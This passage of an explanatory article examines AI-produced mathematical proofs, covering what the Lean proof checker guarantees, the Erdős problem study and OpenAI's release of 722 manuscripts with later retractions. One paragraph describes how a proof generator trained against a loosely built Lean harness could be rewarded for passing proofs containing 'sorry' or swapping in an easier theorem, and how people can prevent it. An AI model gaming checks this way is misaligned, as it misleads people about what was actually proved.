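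OpenAI also attempted First Proof with an internal model, and expert reviewers judged about five of its solutions correct, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. InfoQ reports that people at OpenAI chose the best outputs from multiple attempts. Human verifiers therefore contributed to that result, so it is not directly comparable with Aletheia's six.

### What a formal proof checker guarantees

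Lean is a programming language in which people can write mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check them. A small program called the kernel tests every inference in a proof against the same fixed logical rules, whether a mathematician, a search program or a language model wrote the proof. If the kernel is free of bugs, it is a sound verifier, with the guarantee described earlier.

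The guarantee covers the formal statement, which may not express what its author meant. The fraction from the beginning shows how easily this happens:

```
example : 16 / 64 = 1 / 4  := by decide
example : 16 / 64 = 1 / 49 := by decide
```

Lean accepts both lines, although the second is candidate D's wrong answer. Unless the author specifies otherwise, Lean treats these numbers as whole numbers and rounds division down, so every fraction here equals 0. Both proofs are valid, but neither statement is about fractions. Anyone who knows Lean would spot this mistake quickly, but an error in the definition of an advanced concept can be much harder to spot.

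The Erdős study documents a case in which the problem statement was misleading. Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial version of problem 75, but outside experts then realised that the version in the database wasn't the intended one. The database had faithfully copied it from a paper in which Erdős misstated the problem. A Lean proof of that statement would have passed the kernel's check and left the intended problem open.

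Added axioms can also weaken a result, because the kernel accepts axioms without proof. An author who adds an axiom allowing matching digits to cancel can prove that 26/64 is 2/4, and from that contradiction can prove anything. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, so a reader who checks the list will find the extra one. Lean also has a placeholder for missing proofs, `sorry`, which produces a warning instead of an error.

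A system that uses Lean as its verifier needs other software around the kernel to run the file and interpret the result. If that software looks only for error messages, it will accept a proof that contains `sorry`. If the generator can edit the theorem's file, it can replace the theorem with an easier one. Training a generator against such a setup would reward it for finding these faults, even though the kernel had made no mistake. People can prevent both problems by setting the theorem statement in advance and checking both the finished proof and its list of axioms in a separate installation.

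Feng and colleagues chose prose over Lean for the Erdős problems partly because so little of the research literature has been formalised. A generator limited to formalised results has few to build on. One way around this is to find the proof in prose and translate it into Lean later. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* records that in August 2026 OpenAI released results on ten open problems, with Lean certificates for all ten.

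A certificate made this way doesn't show that the written proof is free of errors. Kevin Barreto, a member of the Erdős team, formalised Aletheia's solution to problem 1051 in Lean, so the theorem holds, but the original text contained a small error, a strict inequality where the argument supports only a weak one. A formal proof has to repair such errors to pass Lean's kernel, but they remain in the original text.

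### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean version could contain errors. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), and readers have to rely on the prose for the rest.

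OpenAI began correcting the manuscripts at once. On 7 October, it withdrew three because of a sign error that invalidated the argument in one and affected two related papers, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports, citing Retraction Watch. It also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations. These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release. The true share with faults is probably higher, since mathematicians need months to review a major result and had barely started.

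Other early reactions are harder to weigh. Channel 24's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) summarises an article by Melissa Lee in The Conversation. A senior colleague of hers found one of the manuscripts so unclear that he would have rejected it as a journal referee. Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the most prominent results and got the reply that the result was a serious hallucination. One language model's assessment of one paper is weak evidence, given how often such verifiers accept wrong proofs and reject correct ones. The proof in the manuscript her colleague read may still be valid, but an expert couldn't check it from the text.

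International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that OpenAI published only results it judged significant, so we can't tell from the release how reliable the model's proofs are in general. The unpublished attempts may include failures, invalid proofs that someone caught, and sound proofs of minor results, in unknown proportions. The Erdős study gave the number of flawed solutions that had passed its verifier, and without a similar count nobody can calculate P(valid | accepted) for OpenAI's model.

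It is also unclear how much selection happened before publication. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it withheld the prompts and the computing time for individual problems. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who advises treating the single-prompt claim as unverified until others can run the model. A Lean proof can't resolve his doubt, which is about how the proofs were produced.

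Mathematicians could learn more from the manuscripts by grading a random sample, half with Lean versions and half without. If the unformalised ones had many more invalid proofs, the difference would suggest how many errors formal checking removes. This evidence would be inconclusive, because the results that are easiest to formalise may also be the ones the model was least likely to get wrong.
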